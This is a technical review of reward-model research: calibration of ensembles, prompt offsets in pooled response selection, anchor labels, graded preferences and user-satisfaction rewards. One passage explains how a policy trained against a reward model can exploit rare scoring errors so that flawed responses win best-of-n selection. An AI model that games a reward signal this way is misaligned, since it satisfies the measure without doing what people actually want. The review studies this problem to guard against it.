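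This reading of an ensemble is a convention, and other researchers use disagreement between members to represent disagreement between people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, models with 70% of the weight should score A higher. Each model can then be used to train its own policy, which preserves minority views that averaging would lose.

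Fitting such an ensemble requires several votes per pair. Halpern and colleagues train the first reward model on the vote shares, train the next one on the remaining error, readjust the weights and repeat. They tried this with eight models on each of four datasets. Three datasets had human votes, averaging between 3.5 and about 7.6 per pair, and the fourth had ten model-based scores per pair.

The baseline was the best possible single reward model whose vote is all-or-nothing. On a 70/30 split, such a model has a squared error of at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Ensembles of two to four models beat this limit on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models. But the baseline ignores the size of the margin. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% with a margin of 0.85, so the result doesn't show that several models predict vote shares better than one calibrated model does.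 The ensemble's advantage is that its members produce distinct, internally consistent rankings that separate policies can be trained to follow.

Few votes per pair also limit how well anyone can measure calibration. With $n$ annotators, even a perfect prediction $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$ against the observed share, which is about 0.05 for a 70/30 split and four annotators. Vote shares on pairs also don't identify the groups, because infinitely many mixtures of opinions would produce the same shares.

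### Responses the policy has yet to write

Every test in this section uses responses that existed before the test began. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution. Policy training breaks this assumption because it is meant to make the policy write responses that score higher than the old ones.

A reward model can be very well calibrated on average and still make errors that a policy can exploit. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that makes it outscore every ordinary response, with a predicted win rate of 99%, but people prefer it only 20% of the time. About one random pair in 500 contains such a response, so the trick adds at most about 0.0016 to the ECE. But a developer who draws 1,000 responses to a prompt will get at least one with the trick about 63% of the time, and best-of-n will then select a response that has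 it. Training a policy against the reward model can make such responses common.

Bai and colleagues saw signs of this problem in the same project that produced the reassuring curves. They asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training and turned the choices into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which rating gaps correspond to win rates. The policy improved a good deal, but the ratings did not match the preference models' predictions. The team traced a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

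They also split their comparison data in half, trained one preference model on each half, and optimized policies against the first. The two models' scores agreed early in policy training, but later the second model scored the policies lower than the first did. That gap may understate how much the first model overrated the policies, since two models with similar training can share errors.

In a third result, their final preference model ordered 74% of pairs correctly on the original test data, 70% on responses selected by rejection sampling and 67% on responses from trained policies. This drop is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model can be less accurate on better responses. Good responses tend to be close in quality, so a calibrated model would predict win rates nearer to 50%.

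To remedy this, they collected new comparisons of the latest policies' responses, retrained the preference model and repeated the process. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on a mixture of old and new responses.

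## Selecting responses across prompts: the Poolwise experiments

Calibration tests on responses to the same prompt cannot detect prompt offsets, which matter when a developer filters a pool of responses to many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether the offsets of real reward models help or harm this filtering.

### Allocation and ordering

In the main Poolwise task, a reward model scores every response in the pool and the developer keeps the 30% with the highest scores. Success is the average quality of the kept responses, according to labels from a source other than the reward model, such as human ratings.

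A selection can fall short because it gives too many places to the wrong prompts, or because the model ranks the wrong responses first within a prompt. To separate the two causes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski keep the model's ranking within each prompt and use the labels to find the best division of places among prompts. The *allocation headroom* is the gap between the actual selection and the one this division produces. The *ordering headroom* is the remaining gap between that improved selection and the top-rated responses in the whole pool.

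Take two prompts, A and B, with two responses each, and suppose the developer keeps two of the four:

| Response | Human rating | Raw score | Mean reference score for the prompt | Raw score minus reference mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| A2 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B1 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Using the raw scores, the developer keeps A1 and A2, whose ratings average 3.0. The two best responses are A1 and B1, which average 3.5, but the model ranks B2 above B1. With the model's ranking within each prompt fixed, the developer could instead keep the top-ranked response to each prompt, A1 and B2, which average 2.5, or both responses to B, which average 2.0. Raw selection therefore divides the places between the prompts as well as possible, and the allocation headroom is zero. The ordering headroom is 0.5, the difference between 3.5 and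 3.0.

The last two columns show what happens when the developer subtracts a different constant for each prompt. The selection becomes A1 and B2, with an average of 2.5. The rankings within A and within B do not change, so the ordering headroom is still 0.5, and the whole loss appears as 0.5 of allocation headroom. The loss also equals the share of the selection that changed (one half) times the drop in rating from the response that left (2) to the one that entered (1).

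### Subtracting each prompt's mean score

The subtraction in the example is called *reference centering*. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated separate reference responses, scored them with the same reward model and subtracted the mean reference score from each candidate's score.

This should improve selection if the offsets are mostly noise, and worsen it if they mostly reflect how well language models answer each prompt.

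The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt has four responses, so the pool contains 1,512 responses, and the top 30% is 454 of them. Two small language models each wrote six reference responses per prompt. Of the six core reward models, three were trained on comparisons and three on ratings.

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating of responses that entered | Mean rating of responses that left | Change in selected helpfulness |
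|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | comparisons | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

Centering lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses for every model at every retention rate from 10% to 70%. Responses selected by raw score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the ratings themselves. Centering lowered the first Skywork model's average by 0.333, which was most of its gain over random selection. The two models with the largest losses were trained on comparisons.

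Selection by raw score still left 0.36 to 0.48 points of allocation headroom but only 0.035 to 0.055 points of ordering headroom, so most of the shortfall came from how places were divided among prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to recover some of it by fitting separate weights for the prompt's reference mean and for the response's distance from that mean. On held-out prompts, this changed selected helpfulness by between −0.011 and +0.018, which is no clear improvement. A predictor that used only prompt-level information, and so scored all responses to the same prompt equally, selected responses averaging 3.02 to 3.15, which was better than selection by the centered score for both Skywork models.

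The result mostly held on two other kinds of task. On RoSE, a set of news summaries whose labels measure how much of the important content each summary covers, centering reduced average coverage for five of the six models, by up to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the five drops were clearly distinguishable from zero. For the sixth model, ArmoRM, coverage rose by 0.003, which could easily be chance. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, centering lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. IFEval favours raw scores because all six candidates passed or all six failed on about half of its 541 prompts, and only information about the prompt can help with those.

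Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prompted Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to rate responses on HelpSteer. Centering these scores also lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses, by 0.098 points with Sonnet and 0.215 points with Haiku.

The size of the loss depends on where the references come from. The original references were two to three times longer than the HelpSteer responses, and references from a third language model produced smaller losses.

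### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

Centering changes the scores of a finished model. A second experiment changed what the model learned about prompt means in the first place. For a group of $n$ responses to one prompt, let $r_j$ be the score, $h_j$ the human rating and $e_j = r_j - h_j$ the error. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2}_{\text{within the prompt}} + \underbrace{(\bar r - \bar h)^2}_{\text{prompt mean}}.$$

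A prompt offset doesn't change the first part of the loss, just as it doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. The second part pulls the prompt's mean score towards its mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one set of models on the full loss, another with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and a third without the second part. All three sets used the same 5,239 HelpSteer training prompts and the same settings, with five random seeds each. The researchers tested the models on 1,123 held-out prompts.

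| Model size | Prompt means in training | Pairwise accuracy | Mean rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7B | permuted | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7B | omitted | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6B | correct | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6B | permuted | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6B | omitted | 0.742 | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the omitted-mean model ordered the most pairs correctly but selected worse responses than the correct-mean model, so a developer who chose between them by pairwise accuracy would choose the wrong one for this task. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct-mean model's selections scored 0.118 points higher (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and they scored higher for every seed. Random selection on these prompts gives 2.850 and sorting by the ratings gives 3.808, so correct means raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from about 39% to 52%.

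A related experiment on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, included an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The 1.7B correct-mean model had no clear advantage over it at picking the best of four responses to a single prompt (0.016 points, with an interval that included zero), but had an advantage of 0.180 points at picking the top 30% of the pool. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the correct-mean model learned from the sizes of the ratings and the Bradley–Terry model only from the choices.

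A judge's scores can correlate reasonably well with quality across a pool of prompts and still be a poor guide for choosing among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference quality labels over the whole pool, which many teams would consider acceptable. But 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels came from differences between prompts. Within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing the top-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

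Ties caused part of that failure. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave the same score to both responses in two thirds of pairs. In a separate test with two candidates per prompt, asking it directly which response was better raised the improvement from 21% to 61% of the maximum possible. Landesberg recommends that developers report agreement within prompts separately, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also do.

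### Where the information comes from

It is surprising that the offsets of models trained on the Bradley–Terry loss are useful, because the loss is the same whatever the offsets are. The best evidence that useful offsets don't have to be trained comes from centering the HelpSteer2 models. Centering reduced selected helpfulness by 0.159 points for the omitted-mean model, whose loss function contained nothing about prompt means, and by 0.141 for the correct-mean model. The reduction was only 0.067 for the permuted-mean model, which was trained towards the wrong means. Useful prompt means seem to arise by default, and training on wrong targets destroys part of them.

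Supervision on correct means must have changed something besides the prompt means, such as how widely the scores spread within each prompt. If it had helped only by improving the prompt means, centering would have removed its whole advantage. On HelpSteer2, centering reduced the advantage over the permuted-mean model from 0.103 to 0.030, but it did not reduce the advantage over the omitted-mean model (0.042 before and 0.060 after).

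Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) found in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that the mean scores can be predicted from the prompt alone. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and scored them with three Bradley–Terry reward models. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the mean score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's text. For one of the reward models, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Within single categories such as mathematics or coding, they explained 19% to 50%.

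They suggest two reasons but call them speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with few responses each, so one standard for all prompts may be easier for a network to learn than a separate one for each. And some responses, such as refusals, may lose their comparisons on almost any prompt. A network that has learned a general penalty for refusals will give a low mean score to a prompt whose responses are all refusals.

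A test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski favours the first reason. They replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the same responses again. Across prompts, the correlation between mean scores and mean human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. If the correlation came from penalising something visible in the response alone, like a refusal, it should have remained. It apparently depends on how well a response fits its prompt. However, the fixed instruction is unlike the models' training data and may have disturbed the scores in other ways.

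Hasanaliyev and colleagues use their predictions to route each prompt to the language model expected to answer it best for its cost. Their router beat a baseline that chose the best model for each category of prompt. This result is not evidence that scores are comparable between prompts, because the router compares models on the same prompt, where the prompt's offset is the same for every model and cancels.

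### Noise in the same offsets

A predictable offset can still be wrong. One way to check is to compute the *between-prompt variance share*, the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. If scores measured quality on a common scale, this share should be close to the share for the quality labels. On HelpSteer2 it was between 0.34 and 0.64 for the six core models and −0.01 for human ratings. (The estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true share is near zero.) On HelpSteer it was between 0.45 and 0.65 for the 18 released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined, and 0.26 for human ratings.

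Human ratings are an imperfect standard here. Random error in individual ratings lowers the human share, and correcting for it on HelpSteer gives values from 0.32 to 0.55. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the responses to a prompt in sequence, so they may have judged each response relative to the other, which would hide differences between prompts. The share is also a poor guide for choosing a reward model, because the model with the lowest share did not select the best responses, and stretching or compressing the score scale can change the share without changing which responses are selected.

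Prompt length provides a more specific sign of error. All 17 released models tested scored responses to the longer half of HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts lower on average than responses to the shorter half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference.

A developer who sets a fixed threshold on one dataset also cannot count on it to keep a similar fraction of another. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six core models it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Some of this increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, since those that passed had average ratings of about 3.2 to 3.4, close to the values on HelpSteer.

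Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of an offset error in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and kept the pairs where this should not affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. They then took responses that did not mention the person's race or gender and scored each under both versions of its prompt with Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B. Because the response was identical, any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

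The average score was 0.243 higher for the white version than the black one and 0.236 higher for the male version than the female one. The white version scored higher in 69% of comparisons and the male version in 74%. A filter that keeps the top 30% of a mixed pool would therefore tend to favour responses to prompts about white people and men, even when the responses are the same. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B is also the model that lost the most from centering in the Poolwise experiments, so the offsets that helped it most on HelpSteer contain this bias as well.

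Demir and colleagues also found a smaller effect on top of the constant difference. Responses scored about 0.09 (race) or 0.15 (gender) higher under the version of the prompt that had produced them than the constant difference alone would predict. Standardizing scores within a prompt removes the constant difference, but this bonus varies between responses, so during policy training it still rewards the policy for writing differently for different groups.

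### Effects on a trained policy

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test that was too weak to show whether better selection produces a better policy. They filtered a pool of training data once by raw scores and once by centered scores, which produced quite different training sets, and used direct preference optimization to train a 1.7B language model on each. Two AI judges preferred neither policy to the other. Both policies also won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the original model, so the training had no visible effect. The judges were also unreliable. When the order of the two responses changed, one judge gave the same verdict on only about a quarter of prompts and the other on about a tenth.

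A higher average rating may also be the wrong goal for training data. Raw selection takes more responses than centered selection does from prompts whose candidates all have high ratings. Language models probably already answer these prompts well, and a policy may learn more from a good answer to a harder prompt.

The experiments are also limited in breadth. The main centering test used 378 prompts with one rating per response, and the summarization and instruction-following tests changed the domain, the source of the responses and the quality measure together. Choosing among nine scorers by selected quality instead of pairwise accuracy gained only 0.040 points on held-out prompts, and the gain disappeared without the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating.

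Removing offsets may make sense in RLHF. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn an offset associated with the form of the prompt and subtract it before policy training. This is consistent with the centering results, because the optimal policy for a prompt does not depend on the offset. Subtracting it therefore removes information that pooled selection uses but RLHF does not need.

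### Comparing responses to different prompts

Asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts is a more direct way to obtain meaningful offsets, because the offsets no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues tested this on two sets of prompts, using 40,000 comparisons in the main setting. Reward models trained on pairs from different prompts selected better responses in best-of-500 sampling than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, because same-prompt labels were then close to random. When the responses differed widely, comparing across prompts brought little benefit but did no evident harm.

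In these experiments, an existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators, with random errors that became less frequent as the score difference grew. The model can compare a recipe with a legal explanation as easily as it compares two recipes, which a person may not be able to do, and any arbitrary offsets between prompts in its scores are labelled as real differences in quality. Best-of-500 sampling, which chooses among responses to one prompt, is also unaffected by such offsets. The results support comparisons between prompts as a way to get cleaner labels, but they don't show whether human comparisons of this kind would improve selection from a pool of responses to different prompts.

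## Giving scores a zero and a unit: reward models trained with anchor labels

A choice between two responses shows which one is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only such choices can always find the policy its developer would prefer.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Suppose two policies differ on only two prompts. Policy A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and policy B improves the wording of a thank-you note. Comparisons within each prompt give each policy one win. A developer who runs a health service wants A, and one who runs a letter-writing service wants B. Both would label every pair of responses the same way, so a training method would get the same data from both and return the same policy, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because they agree on all of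 them.

The theorem assumes that one person, such as the developer, has preferences over whole policies, and that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. This is equivalent to saying that there is some reward $r(x,y)$ for which the developer always prefers the policy with the higher total

$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

It also assumes noise-free choices and requires the method to succeed for every possible set of feasible policies. If one feasible policy gave the best response to every prompt, choices alone could identify it, but such a policy is not usually available in training. Whitfill and Slocum found that in one run of direct preference optimization, 27% of the validation examples they tracked had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

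The Bradley–Terry model is used to estimate the size of a difference from noisy choices, based on how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency can misrepresent how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake, as they would one with dangerous medical advice, so the two margins would be about equal.

To choose a policy, the developer needs a unit that means the same thing on every prompt. The choice does not require a meaningful zero, because a prompt offset raises every policy's total by the same amount. Other decisions do require one, such as whether a response is good enough to show to a user.

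Whitfill and Slocum use money as the unit. Five annotators labelled more than 25,000 pairs of responses with the amount they would pay to replace one response with the other. This took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. A modified version of direct preference optimization then fits the difference in reward between the two responses to these amounts by least squares. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to an annotator.

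In one test, annotators judged individual responses and also chose between two whole policies that differed on three prompts. Training on payments favoured the annotator's preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In ordinary training runs, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often on held-out pairs (51.6% for payments and 51.1% for choices). When the pairs were weighted by payment, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. On purely stylistic differences, training on payments did worse than training on choices (55.6% against 66.7%). This pattern is expected if payments lead the policy to give up some style for substance.

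### Two bars for every response

A Bradley–Terry margin combines how much better a response is with how much people disagree about it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to separate the two with a *Gaussian reward model*. It assumes that the value people see in a response follows a normal distribution, and the network predicts both the mean $r$ and the standard deviation $s$. The predicted preference is

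$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. This is the Thurstone model with a spread that can differ between responses.

Preferences alone don't determine the level of the means or the joint scale of the means and standard deviations. Adding a constant $b$ to every mean leaves the numerator unchanged, and multiplying every mean and standard deviation by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $c$, so their ratio stays the same. The Bradley–Terry model removes the ambiguity in scale by fixing the spread in advance. When all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, both $b$ and $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt.

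Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with two yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors. They record whether the response's value exceeds a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. The probability of clearing bar $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ and solving the two equations gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

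One bar would not be enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. If a response clears a bar at −1 with probability 0.9, its mean is 1.28 standard deviations above the bar. That fits a mean of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 1, but also a mean of 1.56 with a standard deviation of 2. If the response also clears a bar at 1 with probability 0.3, that bar is 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. The bars are then 1.81 standard deviations apart, and also 2 units apart, so the standard deviation is about 1.11 and the mean is $-1 + 1.28 \times 1.11 \approx 0.42$.

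The table compares this response with a more divisive one.

| Response | Clears the low bar | Clears the high bar | Mean | Standard deviation | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 1.11 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.81 | −1.57 |

B has the higher mean and would win about 56% of comparisons with A, but it falls below the low bar three times as often. A developer who mainly wants to avoid bad responses can rank by a low percentile, which puts A first.

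Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimated means and standard deviations converge to the true ones, at a rate limited by the smaller of the preference and anchor datasets. The bars need to be chosen carefully, because the two labels are nearly redundant if the bars are very close together, and almost every response gets the same label if they are extreme.

### Results with anchors from another scorer

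Few preference datasets include such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. The scores came from a Skywork reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models, which rated each response on six qualities such as factual correctness and clarity. The researchers subtracted the training-set average from each score and put the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

They trained on four datasets with several votes per pair. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter models trained on one of them, MultiPref. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better.

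| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Brier score on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on vote shares | 72.6% | 0.203 | 60.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority votes | 69.0% | 0.244 | 59.9% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 78.3% | 0.178 | 60.9% |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 0.151 | 61.3% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% | 0.164 | 60.5% |
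| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.1% | 0.158 | 61.0% |

The gains on RewardBench are large, but those on human preferences are under one percentage point. With HelpSteer2 as the training data, anchors made little difference even to RewardBench accuracy, which was 88.2% without them and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them.

The team then used 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to guide a 1-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, supplied the gold reward on 500 held-out prompts. In best-of-n sampling with $n$ up to 64, the anchored models selected responses with higher average gold rewards than any of the three baselines did, and Skywork anchors worked best. Ranking responses by a lower percentile improved the selections further.

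The team also trained the policy on 20,000 samples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a KL coefficient of 0.02. The gold reward stayed high with the anchored models but soon fell with the majority-vote Bradley–Terry model and the plain Gaussian model. Those two models had performed about as well as the vote-share Bradley–Terry model in best-of-n.

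The best-of-n gains cannot come from a better zero or unit, since neither affects best-of-n. The anchors must have improved the ranking, which extra labels from a strong scorer might do anyway. The Skywork scorer gets 93.1% on RewardBench, ten points more than the MultiPref model trained with its anchors. The baselines were trained without anchor labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of identifying the mean and spread from the value of extra supervision. Imitating the scorer can't fully explain the gains, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets only 81.7%, slightly less than the model trained with its anchors.

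Differences in reward scale may partly explain the PPO result. Training on majority votes produced wider margins than training on vote shares, and the scale of the plain Gaussian model is arbitrary, so the same KL coefficient may have restrained the policies less in those two runs.

The anchored models' zero also comes from the scorer. It is the average score that Skywork or DeepSeek gave the training responses, and the unit depends on how widely those scores varied. Because Fang and colleagues subtract one average for the whole dataset, any prompt offsets in the scorer carry over into the anchors. If the Skywork scorer gives lower scores to responses to longer prompts, as the released models in the Poolwise experiments did, a response could miss the high bar only because the question is long.

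The standard deviations are harder to interpret. The theory assumes that anchors and preferences reflect the same distribution of opinion. In a simulation where this was true, the model recovered both the means and the standard deviations. In the real datasets, several annotators voted on each pair, but the scorer gave each response a single fixed score. The predicted chance of scoring above a threshold therefore depends on how well the network can predict the scorer's score, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

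### Ratings by people

Human ratings would avoid a borrowed zero. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale, then said which was better and how strongly they preferred it. This let the researchers train reward models on ratings and on preferences for the same responses, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

A model trained by regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Giving strong preferences more weight in the loss raised the Bradley–Terry model's score to 92.7, and starting that training from the regression model raised it to 93.7. So ratings and preferences seem to contain partly different information. One reason is that ratings are too coarse to capture some preferences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating,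 annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. RewardBench tests only the order of responses to the same prompt, so its results do not show whether regression produced a meaningful zero.

Measured agreement between annotators depends heavily on which labels the researchers keep. Wang and colleagues used a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair and removing pairs where even these differed by more than two points raised it to 0.843. Also removing pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, also limited to the three most similar labels, had a kappa of 0.791.

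Choosing the three closest labels out of up to five would increase agreement even if the labels were random, so the raw figure is a better guide to how much a developer can rely on a single new judgement from an annotator.

Raters can agree on each response and still give ratings that aren't comparable between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found almost no variation between prompts in HelpSteer2's ratings, so a rating of 3 may mean only "good for this pair". However, training on mean ratings from the original HelpSteer improved selection.

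### Graded preferences

Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" indicate how much better one response is than another, without requiring a rating for each response. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, divide the possible margins between two responses' scores into intervals, one for each label, and learn the thresholds between intervals together with the reward model. The probability of a label is highest when the margin falls well inside its interval.

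This method does not give scores a zero, because it uses only margins, in which the prompt offsets cancel. It doesn't fully determine a unit either. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training margin lies in the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. They stop this growth by penalizing the squared thresholds, so the unit depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

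The learned thresholds predict how strongly people prefer one response to another. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact label for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. Fitting thresholds to reward models that were already trained gave at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

Afsharrad and colleagues' model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the average margin on its errors was 0.501 instead of 3.827. They conclude that the remaining errors are much less confident. But the penalty also limits the scale of the new model's scores, so part of the reduction in margin may be a change of unit. Dividing each model's error margins by its typical margin would give a fairer comparison.

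A further test shifted training labels by one level. Even when every label was shifted, the average RewardBench score stayed close to its original 0.843, because the thresholds moved to compensate. The ranking is therefore robust to annotators who exaggerate, but it also means that "much better" doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in score.

### Quality tiers and satisfied users

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts scores to a fixed range by having the model assign a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The score is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities. The predicted preference is the probability that a rating drawn for one response exceeds a rating drawn for the other. Training on preferences alone pushes the preferred response towards 9 and the other towards 1, even if both are excellent. The researchers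 therefore add labels for individual responses. Training then moves the probability towards ratings of 1–3 for responses labelled "bad", 4–6 for "normal" and 7–9 for "good".

Chen and colleagues measured the ECE for these three tiers against quality labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, so the test concerns absolute scores, not win rates. The ECE was 26.7% for the baseline language model (Qwen2.5-32B), 10.6% after training on preferences alone and 5.2% with the tier labels. The effect on ranking was mixed. The tier labels lowered the model's RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9 but raised its score on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers from 66.1 to 67.3. Chen and colleagues suspect that errors in the training tiers caused the drop. An AI system had assigned those tiers with only simple manual correction, so the meaning of "good" came largely from another model, as it did with the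 anchors.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the reactions of chatbot users. In a sample of real conversations, about 82% of users' follow-up messages expressed no clear opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The team used a language model to sort the messages by satisfaction and discarded the unclear cases, which left about 186,000 labelled responses. The team then trained a reward model to predict four levels of satisfaction from the conversation and the response.

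The team tested whether scores were comparable across conversations by measuring, on 948 held-out responses, how often a response that satisfied its user scored higher than one that did not. The new model did much better than the Bradley–Terry models, but the test was biased in its favour because the satisfaction labels came from the same procedure as its training labels.

On pairs, its ECE was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, after the team had rescaled the margins. Policy training with it raised an 8-billion-parameter language model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for training with ArmoRM. Each training step used the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to the same prompt, so this gain doesn't depend on where the zero is.

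Labels based on user satisfaction can also put the zero in the wrong place, because people often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 labels of this kind, and this moved their smaller model's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses for a whole class of prompts. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts that called for a refusal, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on safety-related prompts that deserved a helpful answer.

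### An option to reject every response

Asking annotators directly whether any response is acceptable gives the zero a more definite meaning. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could answer that neither response was valid, but Wang and colleagues excluded those answers from training. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make them part of the model. The option to reject everything has a score of zero, and the probability of choosing response $i$ is

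$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

If two responses score 1.0 and −0.5, annotators reject both about 23% of the time. If the scores are −1.0 and −2.5, they reject both 69% of the time. The margin is 1.5 in both cases, so among annotators who choose a response, 82% choose the higher-scoring one. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ only by a prompt offset.

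A positive score now means that people would accept the response more often than they would reject it. The standard for acceptance can still vary between prompts, since annotators may tolerate small errors in a poem but not in a dosage. Equal scores on different prompts therefore indicate that the responses are equally acceptable by each prompt's standard, but their quality may differ.

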